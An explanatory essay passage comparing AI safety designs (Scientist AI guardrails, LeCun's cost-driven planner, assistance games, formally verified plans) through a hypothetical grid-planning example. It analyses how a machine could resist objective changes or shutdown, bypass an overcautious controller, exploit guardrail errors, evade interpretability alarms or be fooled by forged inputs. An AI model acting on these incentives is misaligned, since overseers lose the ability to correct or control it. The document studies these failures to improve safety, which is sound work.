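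The configurator is another weak point. Meta AI describes it as setting up the perception module, the world model, the cost and the actor for each task. If it could reduce a safety cost for some tasks, that cost would not be fixed in practice. It seems straightforward for engineers to prevent the configurator from changing the safety terms, but it would still influence the perception and predictions those terms depend on.

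A correctly measured cost can also be the wrong one to minimize. In a LessWrong discussion, *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, one participant objects that costs such as human pain would lead a sufficiently advanced system directly to catastrophe. One reason is that the cost leaves out most of what people care about, so a system could satisfy it in terrible ways. Another is instrumental convergence, which means that systems with very different goals tend to adopt the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The discussion also raises the possibility that the trained modules could develop aims of their own, which no hard-wired cost would govern.

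LeCun answered objections like these in a public exchange with Russell, Bengio and others in 2019. He said that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Competent designers, he said, would make sure they could add terms to the objective when the machine did something bad that nobody had foreseen. He compared these additions to the laws and education that supplement people's inborn drives.

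Engineers do make most machines safer this way, and the approach would probably work for a grid planner whose mistakes are visible and limited. But it assumes that people notice the bad behaviour in time and that the agent lets them change its objective. A plan that scores well under the current cost function may score badly under a revised one, so a capable planner could treat the revision itself as something to avoid. LeCun could add a cost term for resisting changes, but that term would have to be correct from the start.

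### From agents to models, and back

The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives LeCun some support. If every broadly competent agent has a world model anyway, designers might as well build it explicitly. Richens and colleagues cite LeCun's architecture as an example of this approach.

In the proof, the agent has to try an action n times and chooses between two goals, getting a certain outcome at most r times or getting it more than r times. A competent agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and eventually switches to "at most r" as r rises. If the outcome has a 30 percent chance and n is 99, a flawless agent switches at r = 30, the median number of occurrences, which reveals the probability to within about one percentage point.

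The guarantee is weak for rare events, which matter most for safety. For a transition with a 0.1 percent chance and a flawless agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, the bound on the error is about 0.6 percentage points, or six times the probability. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the probability would require goals of about 200,000 steps.

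The theorem also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible harm such as a patient's death. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so it leaves open what an agent has to learn about hidden facts, which Scientist AI is built to estimate. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the method still recovered the agents' environment with a low average error when the agents broke the theorem's condition on competence by failing completely at some goals.

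None of this shows that a system with a good world model is an agent. The theorem starts from competent behaviour and proves only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A weather simulation has a detailed model of the atmosphere but no policy. Richens and colleagues remark, without proving it as a theorem, that an accurate model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further experience. The search may need enormous computing power, however. The rules of Go, for example, model the game exactly, but finding good moves from them alone takes a great deal of computation.

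Turning a predictor into an agent can also take very little. In V-JEPA 2, a sampling method from 1997 was enough to make a predictor control a robot arm. The distinction between Scientist AI and an agent therefore accurately describes the trained network, but it offers little protection once somebody decides to turn that network into an agent.

### An agent built from the Predictor

Bengio now intends to cross the line himself. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast on AI risk, recorded in April 2026, he said that agents are the next step in his research after the guardrail. An honest Predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and an agent can choose its actions by those estimates. In symbols, the simplest version would choose the action a that maximises

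Q(G and S | c, do(a))

where G is the user's goal, S is the safety goal, c is the context and do(a) means that the system takes the action. The negative logarithm of this probability is a cost, so the search has the same form as LeCun's. LawZero describes Scientist AI in similar terms, as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that holds it to account.

Bengio differs from LeCun most importantly in how the agent represents harm. He considers it essentially impossible to write a formula for harm involving people and society. He would instead describe the harm in ordinary language and have the Predictor assign probabilities to the possible meanings. If a plan is dangerous under one reasonable reading of "the hospital loses power", that reading should raise the estimated risk and make a refusal more likely.

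The simplest version would still fail on the grid. Suppose the user's goal is to save at least $30,000. The small reserve has a 95 percent chance of saving that much and a 0.9 percent chance of a long outage. For a compromise plan, the chances are 60 percent and 0.05 percent. If meeting the savings goal and avoiding a long outage are independent, the chance of doing both is about 94 percent with the small reserve and 60 percent with the compromise, so the agent picks the small reserve. The agent needs a separate limit on harm, such as the guardrail's threshold, and should compare savings only among plans within that limit.

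Bengio accepts that a clever policy, trained separately from the guardrail, could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, just as a planner can find errors in its world model. Jailbreaks exploit current systems in much the same way. He called the fully adversarial case hopeless. He proposes using one network as both policy and guardrail, and training it so that the policy doesn't optimise hard where the harm estimates are uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the agent would reject an action when that estimate was low.

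This would remove the contest between a policy and its guardrail, but it would also make them less independent. If the network misses the gas shortage, it will propose the small reserve, approve it and quite possibly report high confidence in the approval.

Bengio claims that such an agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, by which he means one that a randomly initialised network could reach only by incredible luck. The published theorem doesn't cover agents, and an agent's many small risks could add up. Bengio and colleagues mention the option of dividing a total risk budget among separate decisions. If a grid agent acts every fifteen minutes, and its 96 daily actions may together no more than double the odds of harm, each may raise them by only about 0.7 percent. The Predictor would have to detect differences that small for events that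 are almost absent from its data.

Critics have other doubts about the plan. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the proposal neglects what would happen if it succeeded and would run into the same alignment failures as other agents. That criticism is stronger now that Bengio also wants to build agents, although his would at least keep their goals where people could read them. Wiblin reports a worry that the method may be less sound in practice than in theory and may arrive too late to matter. Bengio acknowledges that a competitive agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than his organisation can afford.

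Wiblin also asked whether a system trained to judge statements would be good at practical tasks, since earlier language models knew a lot but struggled to use a web page. Bengio would train it on records of what other agents did and what happened next. The records would have to keep growing as the agent met new situations, and the agent's own choices would affect what they contained. If a cautious grid agent always kept the full reserve on cold nights, its successor would learn almost nothing from ten more winters of records about what happens with less than the full reserve.

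## Assistance games: uncertainty about what people want

LeCun's planner minimises a cost function that its designers fixed in advance, so it may have a reason to resist anyone who tries to change it. Stuart Russell instead proposes a machine whose only aim is to get people what they want, but which starts out unsure what that is and has to learn it from what they say and do. If somebody objects to a plan or reaches for the off switch, the machine learns something about what people want. It therefore has a reason to ask questions, act carefully while in doubt and let people switch it off.

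### One objective and two players

An assistance game is a formal model of this arrangement. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward,

r(s, a_P, a_A; θ)

where s is the state of the environment, a_P and a_A are the actions of the person and the assistant, and θ stands for whatever fixes the person's goal. The person knows θ and the assistant does not. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected total reward. The assistant's policy can depend on everything it has seen so far, but not on θ.

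For the winter plan, θ might be the highest risk of a hospital outage that the controller would accept to save $40,000. If she has refused two plans that saved more money at a lower risk, the assistant should expect her to refuse this one.

Researchers also call the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward and works out how to act. In inverse reinforcement learning, it watches somebody act and works out what reward they were pursuing. In the cooperative version, the person may act partly to teach the assistant, and the assistant can take this into account.

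Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the shared reward removes a reason to deceive people. If developers reward an assistant for answers that people rate highly, it can get more reward by fooling the raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ rather than on ratings, so fooling the person doesn't increase it.

### The off-switch game on the winter plan

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, contains the best-known argument that such a machine would accept shutdown. In the game, a machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to stop it.

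Suppose the plan with the smaller reserve is worth +10 to people with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, because the machine doesn't know how much they would mind the extra risk. Switching off is worth 0 and leaves the usual reserve in place. If the controller always judges correctly, the three options have these expected values:

- acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching off: 0
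- deferring to the controller: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because she stops the plan in exactly the cases where it would do harm. In general, the machine's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the plan's value to people and π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan of that value go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always judges correctly, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The reason is that free, reliable information never makes a decision worse on average. If the controller tossed a coin instead, deferring would be worth −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off.

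The incentive shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. Raise the probability of +10 to 0.95, and acting without asking is worth 8.5, while deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.5. If the controller makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

9.5 × (1 − e) − 1 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This is more than 8.5 only if e is below about 9.5 percent.

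| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The more confident the machine is that its plan is good, the more it loses by deferring to a controller who sometimes refuses good plans. Suppose she stops every bad plan but also refuses 11 percent of the good ones. If the plan has a 0.95 probability of being good, deferring to her is worth about 8.46, slightly less than acting alone. A controller who errs on the side of caution, as most people would want, could therefore give the machine a reason to bypass her.

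A machine is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for a wider range of beliefs and human errors, and also makes deference depend on the machine's confidence in itself and in the person. This is sensible if the machine judges both accurately. If it wrongly gives the winter plan a 99.9 percent chance of being good, it will bypass even a competent controller.

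Designers could deliberately keep the machine uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait for permission but worse at picking good actions. This loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from, and a grid planner has thousands.

### Confidence in the wrong objective

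Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument for deference assumes the machine has a correct model of what people might want. In his example, a machine chooses between a risky step worth 2 − 52θ to people and a safe one worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, so the machine values the risky step at 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the machine takes the risky step whatever the person says. In the 5 percent of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, people lose 50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add.

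A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey, the expected value rises to 0.9. But it becomes negative again if the machine can avoid the situation in which the command works, because the faulty version will avoid it. Rewarding the machine for shutting down fails too, since the sound version then shuts down instead of doing useful work. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something much smaller than a correct model of human values, such as one small verified module. Formal proof works best on that kind of component, as the verification of the seL4 kernel showed.

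A further objection applies even if the programmers make no such mistake. According to *Problem of fully updated deference*, a machine that is unsure of its objective can do better than letting people switch it off by continuing to run, learning everything their behaviour reveals about the objective, and then pursuing its best estimate without them. Since it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

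The winter plan shows how large this incentive can be. If the plan again has a 0.6 chance of being good and the controller errs 10 percent of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 14 × 0.1 = 4.6. Suppose the machine could instead disable the switch, study people until it knew whether they would welcome the plan, and then decide. That would be worth 6 minus any value lost to the study, so it beats deferring if the loss is less than 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and they say that other sources could give a machine reason to disable its switch first and learn afterwards.

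If the machine learns people's true objective, they lose little when it stops deferring to them. But its learning rule may lead it to a different objective no matter how much it observes, and it would then have no reason to accept their corrections.

Russell debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records the exchange. Russell replied that continuing to observe is an action that people might want to stop, so the machine should ask permission to keep observing unless doing so is certain to be harmless. He added that a machine becomes certain of a terrible objective only if its designers gave the true one a prior probability of zero. Even then, they might have included an objective so close to the true one that people would still get 99.9 percent of the benefit, probably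 far more than they could achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine would stop deferring well before it was certain, once further evidence was no longer worth collecting. It would then maximise the average of the objectives it still considered possible. He expects that average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule that people now know how to write.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's conditions protect people when they hold, but they are hard to meet. The machine has to include the true objective, or one close to it, among those it considers, much as Scientist AI needs the gas shortage among its theories. His figure of 99.9 percent also assumes that a small error in the objective causes a small loss. In Carey's example, the error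 was a single wrong sign, but it caused a loss of 50 in a game where the best outcome was worth 2.

A machine with the right objective may still resist shutdown if it has information the person lacks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites such a result by Garber and colleagues. On the grid, for instance, the planner might have pressure readings from the gas network and infer that the controller is refusing because she hasn't seen them. The paper also cites a framework by Nayebi that provably meets a set of conditions for accepting correction and doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences. The framework ranks aims in strict (lexicographic) order, so no amount of a lower aim can outweigh a higher one.

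### Assistants that infer a goal

For years researchers could solve only assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant that cannot see the blueprint tries to help. The pair gains one point for each block it correctly places or removes and loses one for each mistake.

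A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action. A search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The researchers trained it with a simulated person based on recordings of five people. On new houses, the simulated person needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions.

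Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a useful size. It is weak evidence about shutdown, because players could only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, so nobody could switch the assistant off. The blueprint also gave the researchers an exact θ for scoring every action, while a grid operator has no exact specification of what people want.

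Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, come closer to the dispute about correction. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side, the only correct move for that shape but one of two correct moves for the other. If the robot gave the first shape a probability b beforehand, Bayes' rule raises it to

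2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.25, the result is 0.4, so the robot still expects the second shape and puts the last block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side, which also completes the second shape. Whenever the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, the person cannot stop it from building that shape.

This robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative, the robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then put a block on top, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape, whatever it believed before. The proof covers only a special class of games and assumes an ideally rational person. A tired controller may not be sending signals at all.

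*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an earlier experiment in which a simulated person and a robot worked on a cooking task, and success depended heavily on whether the person taught the robot. The pair made the right recipe about 94 percent of the time when the person chose actions rationally to inform the robot, but only 41 percent of the time when the person made noisy choices and did not try to teach. Both figures are averages over several assumptions the robot made about the person.

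*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives computationally efficient methods for a person and an assistant who work together repeatedly. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists accept.

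### Doubt about aims and doubt about facts

An assistance agent and Scientist AI both average over possibilities, but they are uncertain about different things and use the average differently. In the simplest case, the assistance agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(θ | h) × U(a; θ)

where h is what it has seen people do and U is the value of the action under goal θ. Scientist AI's average has the same form, with theories in place of goals and the chance of harm in place of value, but the result is a number that the controller can read and ignore.

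Resolving one kind of doubt doesn't resolve the other. An assistant that knew exactly how much risk the controller would accept could still miss the gas shortage and choose a plan she would hate. Scientist AI could calculate the risk from the gas shortage perfectly without knowing whether she would accept it to save $40,000. But it could treat her preferences as another latent fact, because "the controller would accept this plan if she understood the risk" is a statement about the world, and the Predictor can give it a probability.

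The two designs also need different training. AssistanceZero learned from the rewards that its own actions produced in the game, and an assistance agent that learns while assisting needs that kind of feedback. Consequence-invariance rules out training the Predictor on such feedback.

### Several readings of one specification

The two kinds of doubt overlap when the meaning of "harm" is unclear. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally separate right from wrong behaviour without listing every case. This is a problem for guaranteed safe AI at every level of its specification scale except the lowest, which has no specification, because a proof covers only the wording given to the verifier.

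Their guardrail keeps several interpretations of the instruction, estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Even the hospital rule, which looked precise, can be interpreted in several ways. The numbers below are invented for this test.

| Meaning of "the hospital loses power for more than an hour" | Chance that the operator meant this | Risk with the smaller reserve | Risk with the usual reserve |
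|---|---|---|---|
| The wards have no power from any source | 80% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| The mains supply fails, even if the generators take over | 18% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Any part of the site goes dark, even the car park | 2% | 1% | 0.4% |

If each risk is weighted by the chance that the operator meant that reading, the smaller reserve has a risk of 0.072 percent, which is within the 0.1 percent limit. The guardrail uses a much stricter rule, which limits the chance of violating at least one reading. A night that violates one of the first two readings also violates the readings below it, so this chance is 1 percent for the smaller reserve, and the guardrail blocks the plan. It also blocks the usual reserve, for which the chance is 0.4 percent. The controller then has no permitted plan, because of a reading about the car park that almost certainly nobody intended.

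If the guardrail drops that reading as implausible, it still blocks the smaller reserve, at 0.2 percent, but permits the usual one. That seems reasonable, since a hospital running on generators for an hour is in some danger. The result depends on how unlikely a reading must be for the guardrail to ignore it, just as the veto for the worst plausible theory depended on its cut-off.

Pooling the readings also makes the guardrail stricter as the list grows. If a plan has a 0.01 percent chance of violating each of 20 unrelated readings, it is well within the limit for each one. But its chance of violating at least one is about 0.2 percent, so the guardrail blocks it. Using the highest risk under any single reading would avoid this, but it would not solve the car park problem.

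Bengio and colleagues suggest that when some readings indicate harm, the guardrail can point to the safest option. Here that is the usual reserve, which has the lower risk under all three readings. This is workable for a grid that cannot just stop, but asking the operator whether the car park counts would be cheaper. An assistance agent has a reason to ask, because the answer could change what it does, while a guardrail that only blocks or permits leaves the question to somebody else.

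### What the facts leave open

More data about the grid would improve the risk figures, but it would not show how much risk is worth accepting. *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the ideal solution as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people value. It reports that by 2017 nobody had proposed a formal version that survived criticism.

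Watching people doesn't fully solve this, because their choices reflect their mistakes as well as their values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect person who accepts a plan of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic the person's choices are. The probability depends only on the ratio U/β. Somebody who values a plan at 10 and chooses erratically, with β at 5, accepts it 88 percent of the time. So does somebody who values it at 2 and chooses carefully, with β at 1. If the formula also allowed negative values of β, for people who tend to choose the opposite of what they want, a person who values the plan at −10 could behave in the same way too. No number of observed choices of this kind can separate these cases, so designers have to assume something about how people make mistakes.

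People may also have no settled objective for a machine to find. Astral Codex Ten points out that people want different things at different times, want things without wanting their consequences, and sometimes don't know what they want. The controller might accept the plan at midnight and regret it by morning, even if nothing went wrong. Scientist AI could predict both judgments perfectly, but somebody would still have to decide which one counts.

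Contested moral claims raise the same problem. Bengio and colleagues limit the Predictor to statements that are either true or false. Contextualization would record only that a newspaper called the winter plan unfair to the poorer districts. The Predictor could estimate how many residents would agree, or how many hours each district would spend without power. It could assess whether the plan is unfair only if that question has a true answer, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

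This treatment keeps the Predictor from presenting a popular opinion as a fact, but it also limits what the guardrail can do with a moral instruction. Suppose the operator tells the guardrail to block any plan that treats districts unfairly, and a shortage makes some power cuts unavoidable. Fairness could mean cutting power to every district for the same length of time, or it could mean sparing districts where many people depend on medical equipment at home. Any plan would be unfair under at least one of these readings, so the guardrail would block them all.

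The controller could explain what she meant by "unfairly", as she did for the car park, but the residents hold both views and would still disagree. The basic assistance game doesn't resolve this, because its machine serves only one person's objective. Even if an assistant learned the controller's objective perfectly, someone would still need to decide how much the residents' objectives should count.

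## How the proposals could be combined

None of these designs settles whose objectives should count, but several could supply parts that others lack. Guaranteed safe AI needs a world model for its proofs, and somebody has to write it. Scientist AI produces weighted theories about the world, but it can't prove anything about the plan for the winter night. The obvious combination is to have Scientist AI supply the theories and a verifier prove claims about the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows this because it accepts a distribution of world models in place of a single one.

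### From theories to a released plan

The combined system would be a chain of six steps.

| Step | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| Scientist AI explains the data | Theories in ordinary language, each with a weight |
| A translator formalises the theories | One or more probabilistic programs for each theory |
| Experts and tests audit the programs | The programs that survive, with their weights |
| A verifier checks the plan | An upper limit on the risk under each program or set of programs |
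| A calculation combines the limits | One risk figure, which includes the weight of every theory without a proof |
| A guardrail compares the figure with the operator's limit | The plan or a refusal |

A probabilistic program is computer code that includes chance events, so each run generates one possible version of the night.

The 2025 design of Scientist AI suits the first step better than the 2026 design because it writes out whole theories, while the 2026 design's Predictor shows users only fragments of them. Besides a network trained to sample such theories, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of candidate programs and revises it as data arrive. Engineers could also use the network to guide sequential Monte Carlo and then train the network on the results.

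Either way, the operator gets a sample of theories, not a complete list. If the supplier scales the sampled weights to add up to 100 percent, the calculation gives no weight to the theories it missed. The Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical method, can roughly correct for this. If 1,000 independent draws include 12 theories that came up only once, the theories that never came up probably have about 1.2 percent of the total weight, which is twelve times the operator's limit of 0.1 percent. Even this estimate covers only theories that the network can generate.

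The supplier could instead search for plausible theories that predict harm, though Bengio and colleagues expect this to be harder than approximating the posterior.

Mistranslation is the main danger at the second step. Suppose the supplier proposes that severe cold can cut the gas supply to three power stations at once, and a language model turns this into a program in which each station has a 10 percent chance of losing its gas on a cold night. All three stations fail together on 10 percent of cold nights if the program draws one random number for the shared pipeline, but on only 0.1 percent if it draws a separate number for each station. Both programs run without errors, and a verifier can prove true statements about either.

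Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that keep their meaning when translated into natural language and back. The faulty program might be translated as "in severe cold, three stations may lose their gas supply", which a tired engineer would probably accept. If the same language model translates in both directions, it may add the missing "at once" because it makes the sentence sound more natural. A better test is for the operator to compare the probabilities that Scientist AI and the program give for the three stations failing together. A hundredfold difference would reveal the mistake.

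Even a faithful translation has to be more precise than the original sentence, which leaves open whether the gas is off for four hours or fourteen, and whether the pipeline loses a third of its pressure or all of it. The weight is assigned to the sentence as a whole, so somebody has to divide it among the possible programs or have the verifier use the worst of them.

During the audit, engineers could mistakenly make the plan look safer than it is by removing a theory they consider far-fetched and scaling up the weights of the rest. The calculated risk would fall although nobody had learned anything about the grid. The rejected theory's weight should stay in the calculation as unproved, unless the engineers have evidence against the theory that Scientist AI did not use.

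The audit also helps less if the checker makes the same mistakes as the proposer. If Scientist AI overlooks one mechanism in 20 and an independent checker does too, the pair overlooks only one in 400. But a checker trained on the same text might catch only a fifth of what Scientist AI missed, and the pair would then overlook one in 25. Using a language model from another company may not help much, since it was probably trained on the same accounts of grid failures. A map of the gas pipelines or an interview with someone who maintains them would be a more independent check.

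Some theories will be too large for the verifier. A grid with 300 generators that are each either on or off has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, too many to check one at a time. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like those people use when they think cautiously about what could go wrong. For the hospital, a partial theory might describe the pipeline, the stations on it and the lines into the district, and allow any physically possible behaviour in the rest of the grid. However, if the worst of that behaviour is bad enough, no plan will pass the verifier's check.

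*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends research on building large systems from smaller verified components, which would help here. It also acknowledges that sound simplifications of physical laws are still hard to construct. If the verifier runs out of time before the gas units are due to shut down, the theory it was working on must count as unproved.

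By the fifth step, the unproved weight includes the theories Scientist AI never found, those the engineers rejected and those the verifier could not handle. The calculation treats all of this weight as certain disaster, so the guardrail would very likely block the winter plan.

The refusal could at least come with reasons. If much of the risk comes from the pipeline, the planner could keep running two old units that have their own oil tanks and shut down the others. The verifier might then prove a low risk under the gas-shortage theory, and the operator would still save some fuel. But the unproved weight would block both this plan and the usual reserve. In practice, the operator would probably have to report that weight separately and choose between plans by their proved limits. That is a sensible compromise, but the limit on the certificate would no longer cover theories that nobody has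 thought of.

Explaining a refusal to the planner also helps it find gaps. After learning that the gas-shortage theory blocked its plan, it can look for a plan that copes better with a gas shortage, or for one that passes because the program leaves out some detail. An ordinary search for savings can lead to either. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once refusals change what an agent proposes next, a guardrail's record on earlier proposals may not show how well it will do on later ones. The operator could send the reasons only to the engineers and limit how often the planner may resubmit, but this would also make good plans harder to find.

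### Worden's Engineer AI

In *AI and World Models* (2026), Robert Worden proposes another way to add checked proofs to Scientist AI. His "Engineer AI" would only build devices, such as computer programs, and would produce a theory of how each device works. The theory and tests would support a proof that the device is safe, and conventional software would check the proof before anyone used the device. Worden calls this a build-time guardrail, as opposed to one that judges every action while a system runs.

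For the grid, Engineer AI could spend the summer writing a scheduling program and a proof that all the program's schedules keep the hospital's risk within the limit. The controller would then not need a new proof on a January night. However, the summer proof would have to cover every kind of weather that might occur while the program is in use, which is much harder than proving one plan safe for one night.

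To explain why testing isn't enough, Worden describes a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 answers are right. With an ordinary calculator, we understand the method and can prove that it works for every pair of numbers. Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table, and that nobody could ever build a usable theory of one. This goes too far, since researchers have traced how a language model adds two numbers. But tracing one calculation is much easier than proving how a whole network will behave, so his argument for an external check still holds.

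Worden tried a small version of the idea on several online AI services. A circle crosses the x-axis at a and b, and one of the points where it crosses the y-axis is c. The services had to write a program for its area and explain why the program was correct. The height of the circle's centre is

Y = (c² + ab) / (2c)

and its area is

π × (Y² + (a − b)² / 4)

Most of the services solved the problem, but some of the programs were wrong and some of the explanations did not match the programs. Worden would ask for the explanation in the form of a formal proof, and a conventional checker would reject each attempt until one was correct.

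His example also shows what a proof could add. The formula divides by c, but the problem allows c = 0, in which case the circle passes through the origin and infinitely many circles fit the description. A few tests could easily miss this, but a proof checker would reject any proof that the program always works until somebody added the condition that c is not 0.

Worden also objects to Bengio's plan to use neural networks for the world model, because nobody could then prove general results about it. He would accept networks that only propose proofs or probability calculations for conventional software to check. The software can check a probability by repeated random sampling, which becomes predictably more accurate with more computing power. A correct calculation can still rest on a wrong theory, and Worden expects theories about people to be the most difficult.

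Some skills may also be impossible to turn into a program that anyone can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one she uses to recognise her mother. Scheduling generators is probably a skill that can be written down, like steering a rocket.

### Smaller combinations

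In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues planned to start from a pretrained language model in the short term. Such a model has learned from many published accounts of grid failures, so it could serve as a rough prior. Further training could teach it to sample explanations according to how well they fit the data, which Bengio and colleagues consider feasible given recent work on language models. However, the model would keep its tendency to imitate.

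A language model might also do the contextualization, which would give attackers another target. Bengio and colleagues concede that their design does not rule out attacks on the component that sorts measurements from claims. If that component misclassified a forged maintenance report as a measurement, Scientist AI would treat the forgery as a fact, and each later step would rely on it.

Researchers could use interpretability tools to check the Predictor for beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements. Suppose they have found a pattern of internal activity that usually accompanies gas shortages. If the pattern is strong tonight but the Predictor gives a shortage a very low probability, the guardrail could hold the plan until an engineer has looked at it. Developers should avoid using this alarm as a training signal, because training could then favour networks that make the same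 error without setting it off.

Bengio's near-term plan is to use the Predictor as a guardrail on untrusted agents. In the interview with Wiblin, he describes this as an improvement to the monitors companies already run. It would be easiest with language-model agents, because their plans are already in words or code. If a planner supports its schedule with the sentence "the gas company has confirmed the supply", contextualization would record only that the planner made this claim, and the Predictor would still have to assess whether the claim was true. An objective-driven agent such as Meta's robot arm plans with long lists of numbers, so someone would first have to translate its plans into statements, with the same risk of mistranslation as in the main chain.

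Assistance-style learning could help write the safety specification. An assistant could show the controller pairs of past nights, ask which she would have accepted, and pass on several possible specifications with a weight for each. Dalrymple and colleagues allow weighted specifications, but they require each one to be fully satisfiable, so that a planner has no reason to keep optimizing once it has satisfied it. "Keep the hospital's risk below 0.1 percent" meets this requirement, while "make the controller as happy as possible" does not. Engineers would therefore have to turn the learned preferences into limits, and the controller would need to approve those limits before a verifier used them.

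### Prototypes

Researchers have built some of these parts, but none of the following prototypes runs the whole chain.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies formal verification to guardrails that are themselves neural networks, specifically classifiers that block text that seems toxic. Nobody can check every possible text, so the paper works with the numbers that represent a text inside the network. It defines boxes in the space of these numbers that contain harmful texts, then checks whether the classifier would flag every point in each box.

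The method relies on the final score being a sigmoid, a function that always rises with its input. As a toy example, suppose a text has two internal numbers, z₁ between 1 and 2 and z₂ between 0 and 3, and the classifier computes

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2z₁ − z₂)))

The score rises with z₁ and falls with z₂, so it is lowest at the corner of the box where z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 3, and the verifier needs to check only that corner. The score is 0.27 there and 0.82 at the centre. If the classifier blocks texts that score above 0.5, it blocks a text at the centre but lets one at the corner through.

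The researchers tested classifiers based on three language models, from the small BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, and found such holes in all of them. A second version of the method describes the harmful regions statistically and gives probabilities instead of a yes or no. The results are a good reason not to trust a learned guardrail based on tests alone. But a box can include points that no real text would produce, and a certificate for the boxes would not cover any harmful text that falls outside them.

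*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends ordinary code for every rule that can be written as code. On the grid, a few lines of code could block any command to shut down a fourth gas unit before midnight. The paper reports that such rules prevent a large class of violations without making agents less useful. It also finds that most existing benchmarks for agents do not specify verifiable requirements, and that some requirements still depend on a model's judgement.

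A coded rule can depend only on what the guardrail tracks. A guardrail without memory could protect a particular gas unit but could not count how many units had already shut down. Ray gives a general version of this result.

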